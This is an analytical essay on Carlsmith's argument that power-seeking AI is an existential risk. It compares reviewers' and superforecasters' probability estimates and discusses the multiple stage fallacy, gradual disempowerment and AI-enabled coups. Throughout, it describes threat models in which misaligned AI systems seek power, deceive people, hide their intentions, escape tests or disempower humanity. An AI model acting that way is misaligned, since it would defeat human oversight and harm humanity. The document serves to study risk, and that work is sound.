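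The two reviewers also disagree about Disempowerment, to which Garfinkel gives 30% and Anonymous 1 gives 90%. Multiplying by these answers lowers Garfinkel's estimate from 7.5% to 2.3% and Anonymous 1's from 8% to 7.2%. The match between 7.5% and 8% is therefore partly a coincidence, and different beliefs explain most of the reversal better than different readings of the premises do.

### Testing the idea on all the reviewers

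If people disagreed only about where to draw the line between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, each person's credences in the two premises would multiply to the same number. The logarithms of the two credences would then have a constant sum, so the correlation between the logarithms across people would be −1.

Ten reviewers answered both questions in the standard form. The table leaves out Thorstad, whose 0.1% is so far from the other answers that it would dominate the calculation. For each premise, it shows how far the natural logarithm of each reviewer's answer is from the average logarithm, and then gives the product of the two distances.

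| | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Distance, Alignment Difficulty | Distance, High-Impact Failures | Distances multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 0.01 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
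| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | −0.22 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | −0.50 | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.48 | −1.71 | −0.82 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to −0.46. The squared distances add up to 2.49 for Alignment Difficulty and 3.99 for High-Impact Failures, so the correlation is

−0.46 / √(2.49 × 3.99) ≈ −0.15.

This correlation is very weak, and it depends on one person. Without Anonymous 1, it is about +0.37. If we keep Anonymous 1 and add Thorstad, it is +0.24.

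Nine reviewers are too few to rule out much. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, a conventional 95% interval around the correlation of −0.15 would run from about −0.74 to +0.57. That range excludes the perfect trade-off but includes quite a strong one.

A larger sample would have another problem. People who are pessimistic about AI in general tend to assign high probabilities to both premises, which pushes the correlation between their answers up. If reviewers also draw the line between the premises in different places, that pushes the correlation down. A result near zero could mean that neither effect is present or that they cancel out.

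Another check is to combine the two premises and see whether the disagreement shrinks. The nine reviewers' combined credences run from 7.5% to 67.5%, a ninefold range that is about as wide as the one for High-Impact Failures alone. The variance of the logarithms of these combined credences is only 14% smaller than the sum of the variances for the two premises separately. Without Anonymous 1 it is 32% larger, because the remaining reviewers who are more worried about one premise tend to be more worried about the other.

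Twenty superforecasters answered both questions individually before they began working together, which gives a somewhat bigger sample. A few of their answers for High-Impact Failures were close to zero, so comparing the forecasters' ranks on each premise is safer than using logarithms. The rank correlation is about −0.30, with a rough 95% interval from −0.66 to +0.16, which slightly strengthens the case that people drew the line differently. But one forecaster's two answers multiply to 0.001% and another's to 100%, so a shared belief with the line drawn in different places can't explain this group's answers either.

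Tarsney and Carlsmith come closest to a pure shift. For Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, Tarsney gave 50%, 40% and 50%, while Carlsmith gave 40%, 65% and 40%. They differ on all three premises, but the products are 10.0% and 10.4%. The agreement may be accidental, because Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures, and with this many reviewers we should expect to find a close match somewhere. Even so, the match shows how little we can learn about two people's overall views by comparing their answers to one premise.

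### Answers that depend on the reading

The answer that most looks like a misreading came from Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, who put Catastrophe far below 0.1%. Read literally, this means that if AI systems permanently disempowered humanity, Anonymous 2 would be more than 99.9% sure that it wasn't an existential catastrophe. The published table marks the answer as a possible misinterpretation. Anonymous 2 may instead have given their overall probability of an AI catastrophe, as at least two of the superforecasters seem to have done.

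We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose Anonymous 2 would have given 40% to Alignment Difficulty, which they left blank, and 95% to Catastrophe if they had read it as Carlsmith meant it. If we also put Disempowerment at 1%, the most their answer allows, the product is

0.99 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.15%.

That is 150 times the upper limit they gave for their total, but still lower than every other reviewer's total except Thorstad's. If Anonymous 2 estimated the total directly, correcting the misreading wouldn't change that total. Even their answer for Timelines is uncertain because, according to a note in the published table, "over 99%" might have been "over 0.99%".

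"Planning" caused a subtler misunderstanding. To Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses a simulation to improve its policy, the rule that determines its actions from its observations. He therefore doubted that a simple neural network with fixed connections could plan. On Carlsmith's definition it could, even if its policy stayed the same. They could therefore disagree about whether the same machine was an APS system. Both gave Incentives 80%, so the misunderstanding had no visible effect on the premise about whether people will want planning systems, but it could explain part of the gap between their figures for Timelines, 30% and 65%.

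Thorstad also found "planning" unclear, along with "strategic awareness". He still gave Timelines 75%, ten points more than Carlsmith, so his doubts about the terms didn't make him think such systems were unlikely. Those doubts are more likely to have affected his 20% for Incentives, the lowest answer to that premise.

The Incentives premise is easy to misread. A footnote on the reviewers' form explained that if people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. So the premise can be true even if nobody wants an AI system that understands power, as long as such a system is the best way to get the work done. Someone who missed the footnote might well give a low answer. Three reviewers gave 50%, though they may have expected other kinds of AI to do the work. If Thorstad's low answer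 came entirely from a misreading and he raised it to 80%, his total would rise only from 0.00002% to 0.00009%.

Tarsney's 80% for Catastrophe involves a different sort of ambiguity. He thought that in some futures where AI systems take power, people should have given it to them but didn't. In those futures, losing control might turn out better than keeping it. More precise wording could settle whether such a future counts as a catastrophe, but people would still disagree about what humans owe AI systems. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith calls Catastrophe, the last premise, substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gives that as a reason not to defer to forecasters on it. Raising Tarsney's estimate for Catastrophe to 95% would only raise his total from 3.5% to 4.2%.

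Some answers probably depend on how the report describes AI systems, even where everyone understands the premise the same way. Garfinkel worried that talk of a system's "objectives" makes people picture something single-minded and restless. A couch potato also has objectives, plans and a fair understanding of power, but spends the evening playing video games. Carlsmith agreed that word choice affects people's intuitions. If we think about behaviour, conquering the world seems like one strange thing among many that a system could learn to do, but seeking power seems much more natural if we think about objectives. He still doubted that the comparison with a couch potato was reassuring, since the systems he has in mind are also far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

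Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought Carlsmith's focus on avoiding catastrophe might lead people to give risk estimates that are too low. He preferred to ask how likely people are to reach a safe state, where it is very hard for anyone new to develop a misaligned APS system. If that state is hard to reach, very high probabilities of failure may be justified, although they feel overconfident. Carlsmith thought asking about the best outcomes would bring in too many factors outside his report.

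### Disagreements that no rewording would remove

Kokotajlo gave Alignment Difficulty 75%, and Thorstad gave it 0.1%. If we multiply each man's six answers, Kokotajlo's result is about two million times Thorstad's. The ratios for the six premises, in order, are roughly

1.03 × 4.5 × 750 × 3 × 190 × 1 ≈ 2,000,000.

Nearly all of the gap comes from Alignment Difficulty (750) and Disempowerment (190).

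Suppose Thorstad read Alignment Difficulty too strictly. On the loosest possible reading, he would give it 100%, but his credence in High-Impact Failures would then have to fall from 30% to 0.03%, so the product of the two would still be 0.03%, compared with Kokotajlo's 67.5%. Changing the reading could raise Thorstad's total only if he expected many catastrophes in futures where alignment isn't much harder.

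His later work makes that unlikely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking needs a strong version of the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power, and that none of the leading arguments establishes a strong enough version. He raised the same objection in his review, where he asked for a more positive argument for the claim.

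This objection can't explain his 0.5% for Disempowerment, because for that question he had to assume that misaligned AI systems had already sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Even then, he doubts that humanity would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo gave 95% because he sees many ways that useful warning shots could fail to happen, and he doubts that people would respond well to any that did. They disagree about how well a damaged world would recover.

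Aschenbrenner provides a cleaner comparison because he gave exactly Carlsmith's answers to Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. But his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he gave lower answers to Timelines, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. The three identical answers are limited evidence that the two agreed, because reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers. Four of the eleven who answered Incentives gave exactly his 80%, and some of them may have kept his figure because they had no better one.

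Some of this disagreement was also a misunderstanding. Aschenbrenner thought an AI takeover would require either one system that suddenly became far more capable than all the others, or many systems that worked together to deceive people for years. Carlsmith said his argument needed neither, since systems around the world could all be misaligned because nobody had learned how to align them.

Once he had cleared this up, Carlsmith still thought they disagreed about how well people could hold out if they never learned to build aligned APS systems. He thought the defences Aschenbrenner relied on would work only temporarily, if at all, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. No definition of disempowerment would settle how long such defences would last.

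The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and lower ones to the last three, as we would expect if they read the early premises loosely. If they shared Carlsmith's beliefs but read Alignment Difficulty loosely enough to give it 58%, they should have given High-Impact Failures about 45%. They gave it 25%, so moving that one boundary could explain about half of the drop from his 65%. Some of the rest could come from counting less capable systems as APS systems.

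But Disempowerment and Catastrophe multiply to 2% for the panel and 38% for Carlsmith. The panel's median is lower on both, so moving the line between them doesn't explain the difference. Carlsmith thinks people mostly have the same arguments in mind, so much of the difference comes from how heavily they weigh them. He has moved a little towards the superforecasters' view, but he didn't find their written reasons very persuasive, and he is unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions.

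The concerned and sceptical forecasters were still about 20 percentage points apart after eight weeks of discussion with agreed definitions, which suggests that their disagreement was not mainly about wording. The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for questions that events would soon settle and that might change participants' minds, but it expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

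### How much can wording explain?

Wording could explain a large part of the disagreement about individual premises. In the worked examples above, someone with Carlsmith's beliefs could give Alignment Difficulty anything from 35% to 95%, depending on what counts as deployment and how small a lapse counts as misalignment. Of the eleven reviewers who estimated that premise, eight gave probabilities within this range, and Garfinkel, Wallace and Thorstad gave lower ones.

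The wording explains much less of the disagreement about the total. In the earlier examples, the largest changes came from reading a premise one way and then conditioning on a different reading of it. This multiplied Carlsmith's total by a little over two and Garfinkel's by about six.

Thorstad and Anonymous 2 have by far the lowest totals. Among the other ten reviewers, the highest total is about 190 times the lowest. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers 13% of that range and a factor of six covers 34%. These figures suggest that wording explains between an eighth and a third of the spread among the ten, though the limits are rough because several reviewers could have made mistakes in opposite directions. Across the full range, from Thorstad to Soares, the same two factors cover only about 5% and 12%. Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential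 risk?"* that even the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5% was large enough to imply "significant object-level disagreement".

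## Does dividing the argument into more steps push the answer down?

It can, if people make a small mistake on each premise and most of these mistakes lower the answer. Without such mistakes, the number of steps wouldn't matter. By the chain rule, a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from three, six or thirty premises, as long as the target event stayed the same.

### The multiple stage fallacy

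Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this worry the multiple stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

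Yudkowsky describes three mistakes. First, people judge a later stage by how it looks today instead of imagining that they have already seen every earlier stage happen. Even people who know this rule may not change their minds enough, because an imagined surprise is less convincing than a real one. Second, people overlook ways to reach the outcome without going through every stage. Third, they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

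The first mistake can have a large effect when several premises share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is bad at handling dangerous technology, and that each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is and a 30% chance otherwise. Each premise is then 60% likely at the start, and multiplying four of those probabilities gives 13%. But each premise that comes true is evidence that society is bad at handling dangerous technology, so the correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, which multiply to 33%.

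Silver's forecast is weaker evidence of a general bias than it first appears. Traders in the markets knew that Trump had passed the first four stages and how easily he had done so. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of those four stages and use the markets' 74% for the remaining stages together, the original forecast rises only to 4.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, allows that Silver may not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance in advance.

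Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people when they die, in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For instance, he thought simulating a revived person's mind was unlikely to cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also saw only one route to revival that was likely enough to matter. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and fully absorb what they would mean.

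A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that Kaufman might have missed a connection between his steps. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, perhaps cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody developed revival technology.

Kaufman defended the general method by pointing out that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will get through each step towards a purchase. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But a business can measure how many people complete each step and correct its estimates, and nobody can do that for AI takeovers. Kaufman's request for more examples was fair, since Yudkowsky had offered only two.

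Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems in his report, but replies that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen for the conclusion to be true. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone judging that prediction should split it into its separate events.

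Carlsmith also suggested shared causes that might link his own premises: very fast AI progress, a generally incompetent civilisation, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. But he saw little real connection between how easy alignment is and either when the systems arrive or how well society responds. If he is right, learning that the early premises are true should change his credences in the later ones less than in the example with four premises.

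### What experiments on divided questions show

Psychologists have found that dividing a question can also push the answer up. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the probability that a death in the United States had various causes. The average answer for natural causes was 58%. When they divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. They attributed the increase to people thinking of more evidence for a possibility when a question mentions it explicitly.

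This result doesn't carry over directly to Carlsmith's chain. The causes of death were alternatives, so their probabilities add, whereas his premises must all be true. But each premise also suggests a way to avoid catastrophe, and a longer list of these could make survival seem more likely. A longer list of routes to catastrophe could make survival seem less likely.

Support theory also assumes that a person's probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, so we would expect Carlsmith's positive and negative versions to match. The match therefore doesn't tell us whether six premises are too many.

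Fox and Clemen (2005) provide better support for the worry about middling probabilities. In the five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people tended to spread probability too evenly over whatever options a question listed, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. The effect was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

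A yes-or-no premise has two options, so people who spread probability too evenly between them give answers too close to 50%. The studies didn't test chains of conditional probabilities, but if the same habit applies to them, its effect depends on the correct probabilities. The table uses an example with six equally likely premises and a person whose answers are a tenth of the way from the correct probability to 50%.

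| Correct probability of each premise | Correct total | Person's answer for each premise | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 86% | 40% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 14% | 0.0008% |

The habit lowers the total when the premises are likely and raises it when they are unlikely. It would make someone like Kokotajlo, who gives every premise a high probability, sound too optimistic, and it could make a firm sceptic's total too high.

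An older experiment, in Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), tested a chain of events directly by letting people choose between bets. They tended to prefer a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. With the marble put back after each draw, the seven-draw bet has only a 48% chance of winning. People also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although the latter has a 52% chance of winning.

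The first choice supports Carlsmith's reply, since people seem to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when every step looks likely. A direct estimate of AI risk could be too high for the same reason. The second choice suggests that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen, which matters if many developers could each cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises are much harder to judge than either choice, where the odds were known and the draws were independent.

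There is little evidence on whether dividing a question makes forecasts more accurate. *Judgmental Forecasting* (2006), a review of 25 years of research by Lawrence and colleagues, found only a few studies that compared divided forecasts with undivided ones. Some found that dividing helped, but those studies were about patterns over time, and forecasters estimated components such as the trend and the seasonal variation separately. The review also warns that dividing a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people out. Alignment Difficulty, which requires comparing two kinds of hypothetical system, could easily be harder to judge than the overall risk.

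### Multiplied and direct estimates

If using more premises pushes estimates down, people's direct estimates should be higher than the products of their probabilities for the premises. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises and an overall estimate. For eight of them, the overall estimate is within about a percentage point of the product. Levinstein's probabilities multiply to 11%, and his overall estimate was 12%. But reviewers could have calculated their overall estimates by multiplying, as Lifland did, so we can't infer from the close match what they would have estimated without the premises.

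Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his total was 65%. To reach 65% without changing his answer for Timelines, he would have to raise the average of the other five from about 89% to 97%. Someone could easily hesitate to write down five probabilities that high. His total might also include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises, although the form asked about those that do. In that case, the gap wouldn't show a bias.

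A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that someone could add premises that are almost certainly true, such as that the universe hasn't collapsed in the meantime. If a forecaster is too modest to give any premise a probability above 99%, ten such premises lower the final estimate by about a tenth.

Soares's answers to the three-premise version gave him 77%, and he guessed that six premises would give him less. He then quickly assigned the six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%.

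Only about half of that drop comes from dividing a step. Soares had given 95% to the last step of the short version, and he got a combined 90% when he split it into three. The rest of the drop comes from Alignment Difficulty, which he lowered from 95% to 90%. In the longer version, that estimate also assumes strong incentives, but he considered those certain, so it should have stayed the same. He was choosing numbers to the nearest five points, and a single increment accounts for the change.

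Soares also suggests a rule of thumb that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* premises, their totals will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith's three-premise version gave about the same total as his six-premise one, and it should have given a much higher total if this tendency explained most of his answer. The comparison is an imperfect test because he was trying to make the two versions agree. The reviewers' totals also range from 0.00002% to over 77%, so the number of premises clearly doesn't determine the answer.

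The superforecasters' final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median total was 1%. This gap fits the predicted bias, but it could also appear if every forecaster's total equaled the product of their own six probabilities, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products.

Suppose three people answer two premises. The first gives 100% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of 20%, 20% and 4%, and the median total is 20%. None of the three has made a mistake, yet the product of the medians is a fifth of the median total, as it is for the superforecasters.

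Individual answers are more informative. At least three superforecasters gave totals that were too high for their own premises. Two of them, AI Experts #4 and #9, may have misread the question about Catastrophe. The third, AI Expert #10, gave an average of 0.054% for High-Impact Failures but about 0.1% for the total, even though the total can't be higher than the probability of any one premise given the earlier ones. These gaps are in the direction that Yudkowsky would predict, but misreading, or carelessness with very small numbers, would explain them at least as well as reluctance to give high probabilities.

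### Does survival need more things to go right?

In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true. Soares thinks this is backwards and that survival requires several things to go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research community handles it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070. Soares doesn't endorse these figures, but he suspects that Carlsmith's total depends mostly on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

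Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that it depends on how likely humanity is to need all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

We can put numbers on this reply. Suppose people certainly survive if all three conditions hold, and have a chance *s* of surviving otherwise. Their overall chance is then

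0.225 + 0.775 × *s*.

If *s* is zero, the result is Soares's 22.5%, and if *s* is 50%, it is 61%. To reach Carlsmith's 95%, *s* would have to be about 94%, so he would have to be very confident that people could manage without at least one of the three. That is a disagreement about the world, and Carlsmith's six premises don't cover it directly.

Lifland raises a related objection when he proposes focusing on how to reach a safe state. He compares AI policy to a strategy board game, in which good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are very likely to win, instead of only trying to avoid losing on the next turn. For AI, the final win condition is a world where aligned systems are doing a great deal of good and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned one that ruins it. An intermediate win condition might be an agreement between the main developers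 to slow down, while safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones and researchers work on alignment.

Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage people to picture a particular system, or group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. People may then forget how many developers there could be. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

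Carlsmith agreed that people need to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he wanted to leave out several other ways to miss a near-ideal future, such as misuse of aligned AI, a mediocre outcome without an obvious catastrophe, or a disaster unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of these were outside the project's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

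Lifland's narrower question seems more useful. A forecaster could estimate the chance of reaching a state that is safe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe without reaching one. These two chances should add up to 100% minus the forecaster's total risk from power-seeking AI. If they don't, at least one of the estimates is wrong, although the comparison can't show which.

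### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The same argument came up after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI, which he considered alarmingly high. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the estimate was an example of the multiple stage fallacy.

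The blogger gave the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of five stages. The table turns these into chances that things go wrong.

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods also fail | 30% |
| People don't shut the systems down after near misses | 40% |
| The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
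| All five | 2.6% |

He knew about the fallacy and said he hadn't committed it, because each of his probabilities assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought his case was different from Silver's, since a candidate who wins the early stages will probably win the later ones, but everyone won't necessarily die if alignment fails. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget how quickly probabilities shrink when multiplied.

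Harms replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objected especially to the blogger's appeal to "the outside view on each step", meaning a general sense of how uncertain such claims are. Someone judging the fourth stage is supposed to imagine a particular world in which several safeguards have already failed.

Harms showed that the same habit can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose we divide the next hundred years into single years and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because that sounds reasonable. The chance of a catastrophe is then 63%. But if people had already lived safely with superintelligence until 2092, they would have good evidence that the risk in 2093 was much lower than 1%. Dividing the argument this way raises the estimate because humanity has to survive every one of the stages.

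Harms also argued that the stages leave out several routes to disaster, including misuse by people, gradual loss of power, and a single rogue system that threatens everyone with a weapon. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8%, so his 2.6% was not meant to cover every danger from AI.

The boundary between the second and third stages was unclear too. The second refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Harms took this literally and criticised it at length, then added a correction after a reader suggested that the blogger meant ordinary alignment methods in general. The broader reading moves some ways to succeed from the third stage to the second, so a consistent person would change both probabilities but keep the same total.

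The blogger's estimate is weakest where one failure is evidence about the next. If ordinary training fails even though companies have strong reasons to make it work, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so more sophisticated methods are also more likely to fail. If that raised the third probability from 30% to 60%, his total would double to 5.2%. Systems that were still misaligned after both kinds of training might also be better at hiding their intentions, so people would have fewer near misses to react to. Raising the fourth probability from 40% to 60% as well would bring the total to 7.8%, three times his original estimate, with the same number of stages.

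## Which catastrophes fall outside the premises?

Power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 even if one of the six premises is false. The product of a person's six credences is therefore a lower bound on the probability they should give to this kind of catastrophe. The product could still exceed the real risk, because the credences could be too high.

The probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises are true is easy to confuse with the probability of any catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that Carlsmith gave about 5% for both.

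### How much to add

If E stands for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, then

P(E) = P(all six premises are true) + P(E happens, but at least one premise is false).

Carlsmith estimates a 5.1% chance of a catastrophe in which all six of his premises are true. He adds perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes in which at least one premise is false, which brings his total to about 6% or 7%. His premises therefore cover between 72% and 84% of the total risk.

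Lifland's credences in the six premises multiply to 30%, and he predicted a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, so the premises cover 75–86% of the risk he estimates. The two ranges are similar but measure different things, because Lifland's extra 5 to 10 points include every sort of AI catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith leaves out those that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as ones in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

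In 949 of Carlsmith's 1,000 imagined futures, at least one premise is false. Adding one or two percentage points to the risk estimate means assuming that 10 to 20 of those 949 futures end in catastrophe anyway. The table gives an invented example of where 15 such catastrophes might occur.

| First premise to fail | Futures that drop out | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 350 | 1 |
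| Incentives | 130 | 3 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 312 | 10 |
| High-Impact Failures | 73 | 1 |
| Disempowerment | 81 | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 949 | 15 |

Most of them are in the Alignment Difficulty row, because in those futures APS systems are feasible and people badly want them. Even so, only 10 of that row's 312 futures (about 3%) end in catastrophe, compared with 51 of 208 (about 25%) when alignment is much harder. If 10% of the 312 did, the total would be 8.7% instead of 6.6%. Even if weak incentives and easy alignment accounted for half of the risk, the most Carlsmith would allow, his total would be only about 10%.

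### Power-seeking that breaks a premise

Systems that don't qualify as APS might still seek power, for example out of habit, without understanding what the power would do for them. But a system that falls short on capability is no better than the best people at any of the tasks that bring power, so it could probably take over the world only if its opponents were very careless. A lower bar for APS systems would include most of these cases, but Carlsmith already set the bar fairly low, so there may not be many to add.

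Researchers might also build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even if simpler tools could do all the work that customers pay for. But curiosity is a weak motive for spending huge sums on training. This case also matters less than it did in 2021 because AI companies now compete to sell systems that plan and act. Carlsmith could include this case by changing the second premise to say that people build APS systems, whatever their reasons.

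A third possibility is that alignment is easy but somebody gets it wrong. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft imagined a "crazy teenager" who builds a misaligned APS system in a basement. Society knows how to align such systems, but the teenager doesn't take even the precautions that are in their own interest. This differs from ordinary misuse because the teenager doesn't want to hurt anyone.

If alignment is easy, however, everyone else should have aligned systems, many of them running on far more computing power than the teenager can afford. Those systems could probably contain the rogue one, unless attacking is much easier than defending. The third premise would cover this case if it said only that someone deploys a practically PS-misaligned system.

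Lifland also thought the premises missed systems that don't look attractive to deploy but are deployed anyway. A thief might release one, or it might break out of a test, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. A developer who knows that a system is dangerous has good reason to secure it, so these cases require a serious lapse. The new third premise would include them too, if "deploys" covers accidents.

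### Catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking

Some scenarios don't involve an AI system that seeks power against its designers' wishes. The best known is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) contrast with a sudden loss of control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits them with the term.

In this scenario, organisations replace people with AI systems that do the same jobs better or more cheaply. Companies and governments consider what people want partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As they need people less, people lose influence. This can happen even if each replacement looks sensible and the AI systems don't seek power or work together.

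*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. People might gain more effective control over their situation. The paper also raises the possibility that they could deal with problems as they emerge. Resistance to an AI takeover or a coup may fail because, by the time either is apparent, powerful AIs or people are pushing for it, but a slow loss of influence may leave more time to react.

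One objection depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A system that faithfully serves a ministry or a company may not serve the people nominally in charge of it. The British government, for example, acts in the king's name, but he decides little. *Why do we need social singularity?* also points out that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and a long interruption would give people more time to respond.

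Carlsmith's argument would need more than a modest redefinition to cover gradual disempowerment. The fourth premise would have to drop misaligned power-seeking, which causes the catastrophe in his account, and the requirement of a trillion dollars of damage, because the economy could grow throughout. The fifth premise would still have to specify whether people who gave up power voluntarily, one step at a time, count as disempowered.

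A small group of people could also use obedient AI to seize power for themselves. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that check. Haydn Belfield, another commenter on the draft, went through Carlsmith's list of 11 factors that could help a misaligned system gain power, including hacking, money and social influence. Belfield thought 10 of them were also relevant to a small group with advanced AI. The exception was destructive capacity, though people could presumably use that too.

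Human rulers might be less dangerous in the long run, because they die, quarrel with their allies and usually want some things that other people value. But AI could make their rule more durable by replacing the allies who might turn on them. Carlsmith told Belfield that he was definitely concerned about misuse, but wanted his report to focus on misalignment. He also mentioned that some kinds of technical work are more relevant to misalignment than to misuse.

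Carlsmith could easily reword the fourth premise to include people who use AI to seek power, but the third premise would still be a problem. A coup works best with AI that does what its users want, so easy alignment makes this danger worse. The chain removes all 312 futures in which alignment isn't much harder, and many of the coups could be in those futures, so coups need a separate chain of premises.

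Other kinds of misuse don't involve taking power. Someone might use AI to engineer a pandemic, or AI might make a nuclear war more likely. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, tries to estimate all these dangers together. It gives a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control and 6.0% from everything else, if AGI arrives by 2070. On these figures, an estimate that covers only loss of control would miss about half of the existential risk from AGI.

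The calculation starts with two forecasts from the website Metaculus, a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if that happened. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100. The essay then divides by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. It splits the 26% into types of catastrophe and estimates the chance that humanity would never recover from each.

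Dividing by 65% assumes that every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a future where AGI arrives by 2070. If a fifth of them happened in other futures, the 26% would fall to about 21%, and the later figures would fall by the same proportion. The figures for loss of control and for everything else would still be nearly equal, but that result depends on the essay's own rough judgements.

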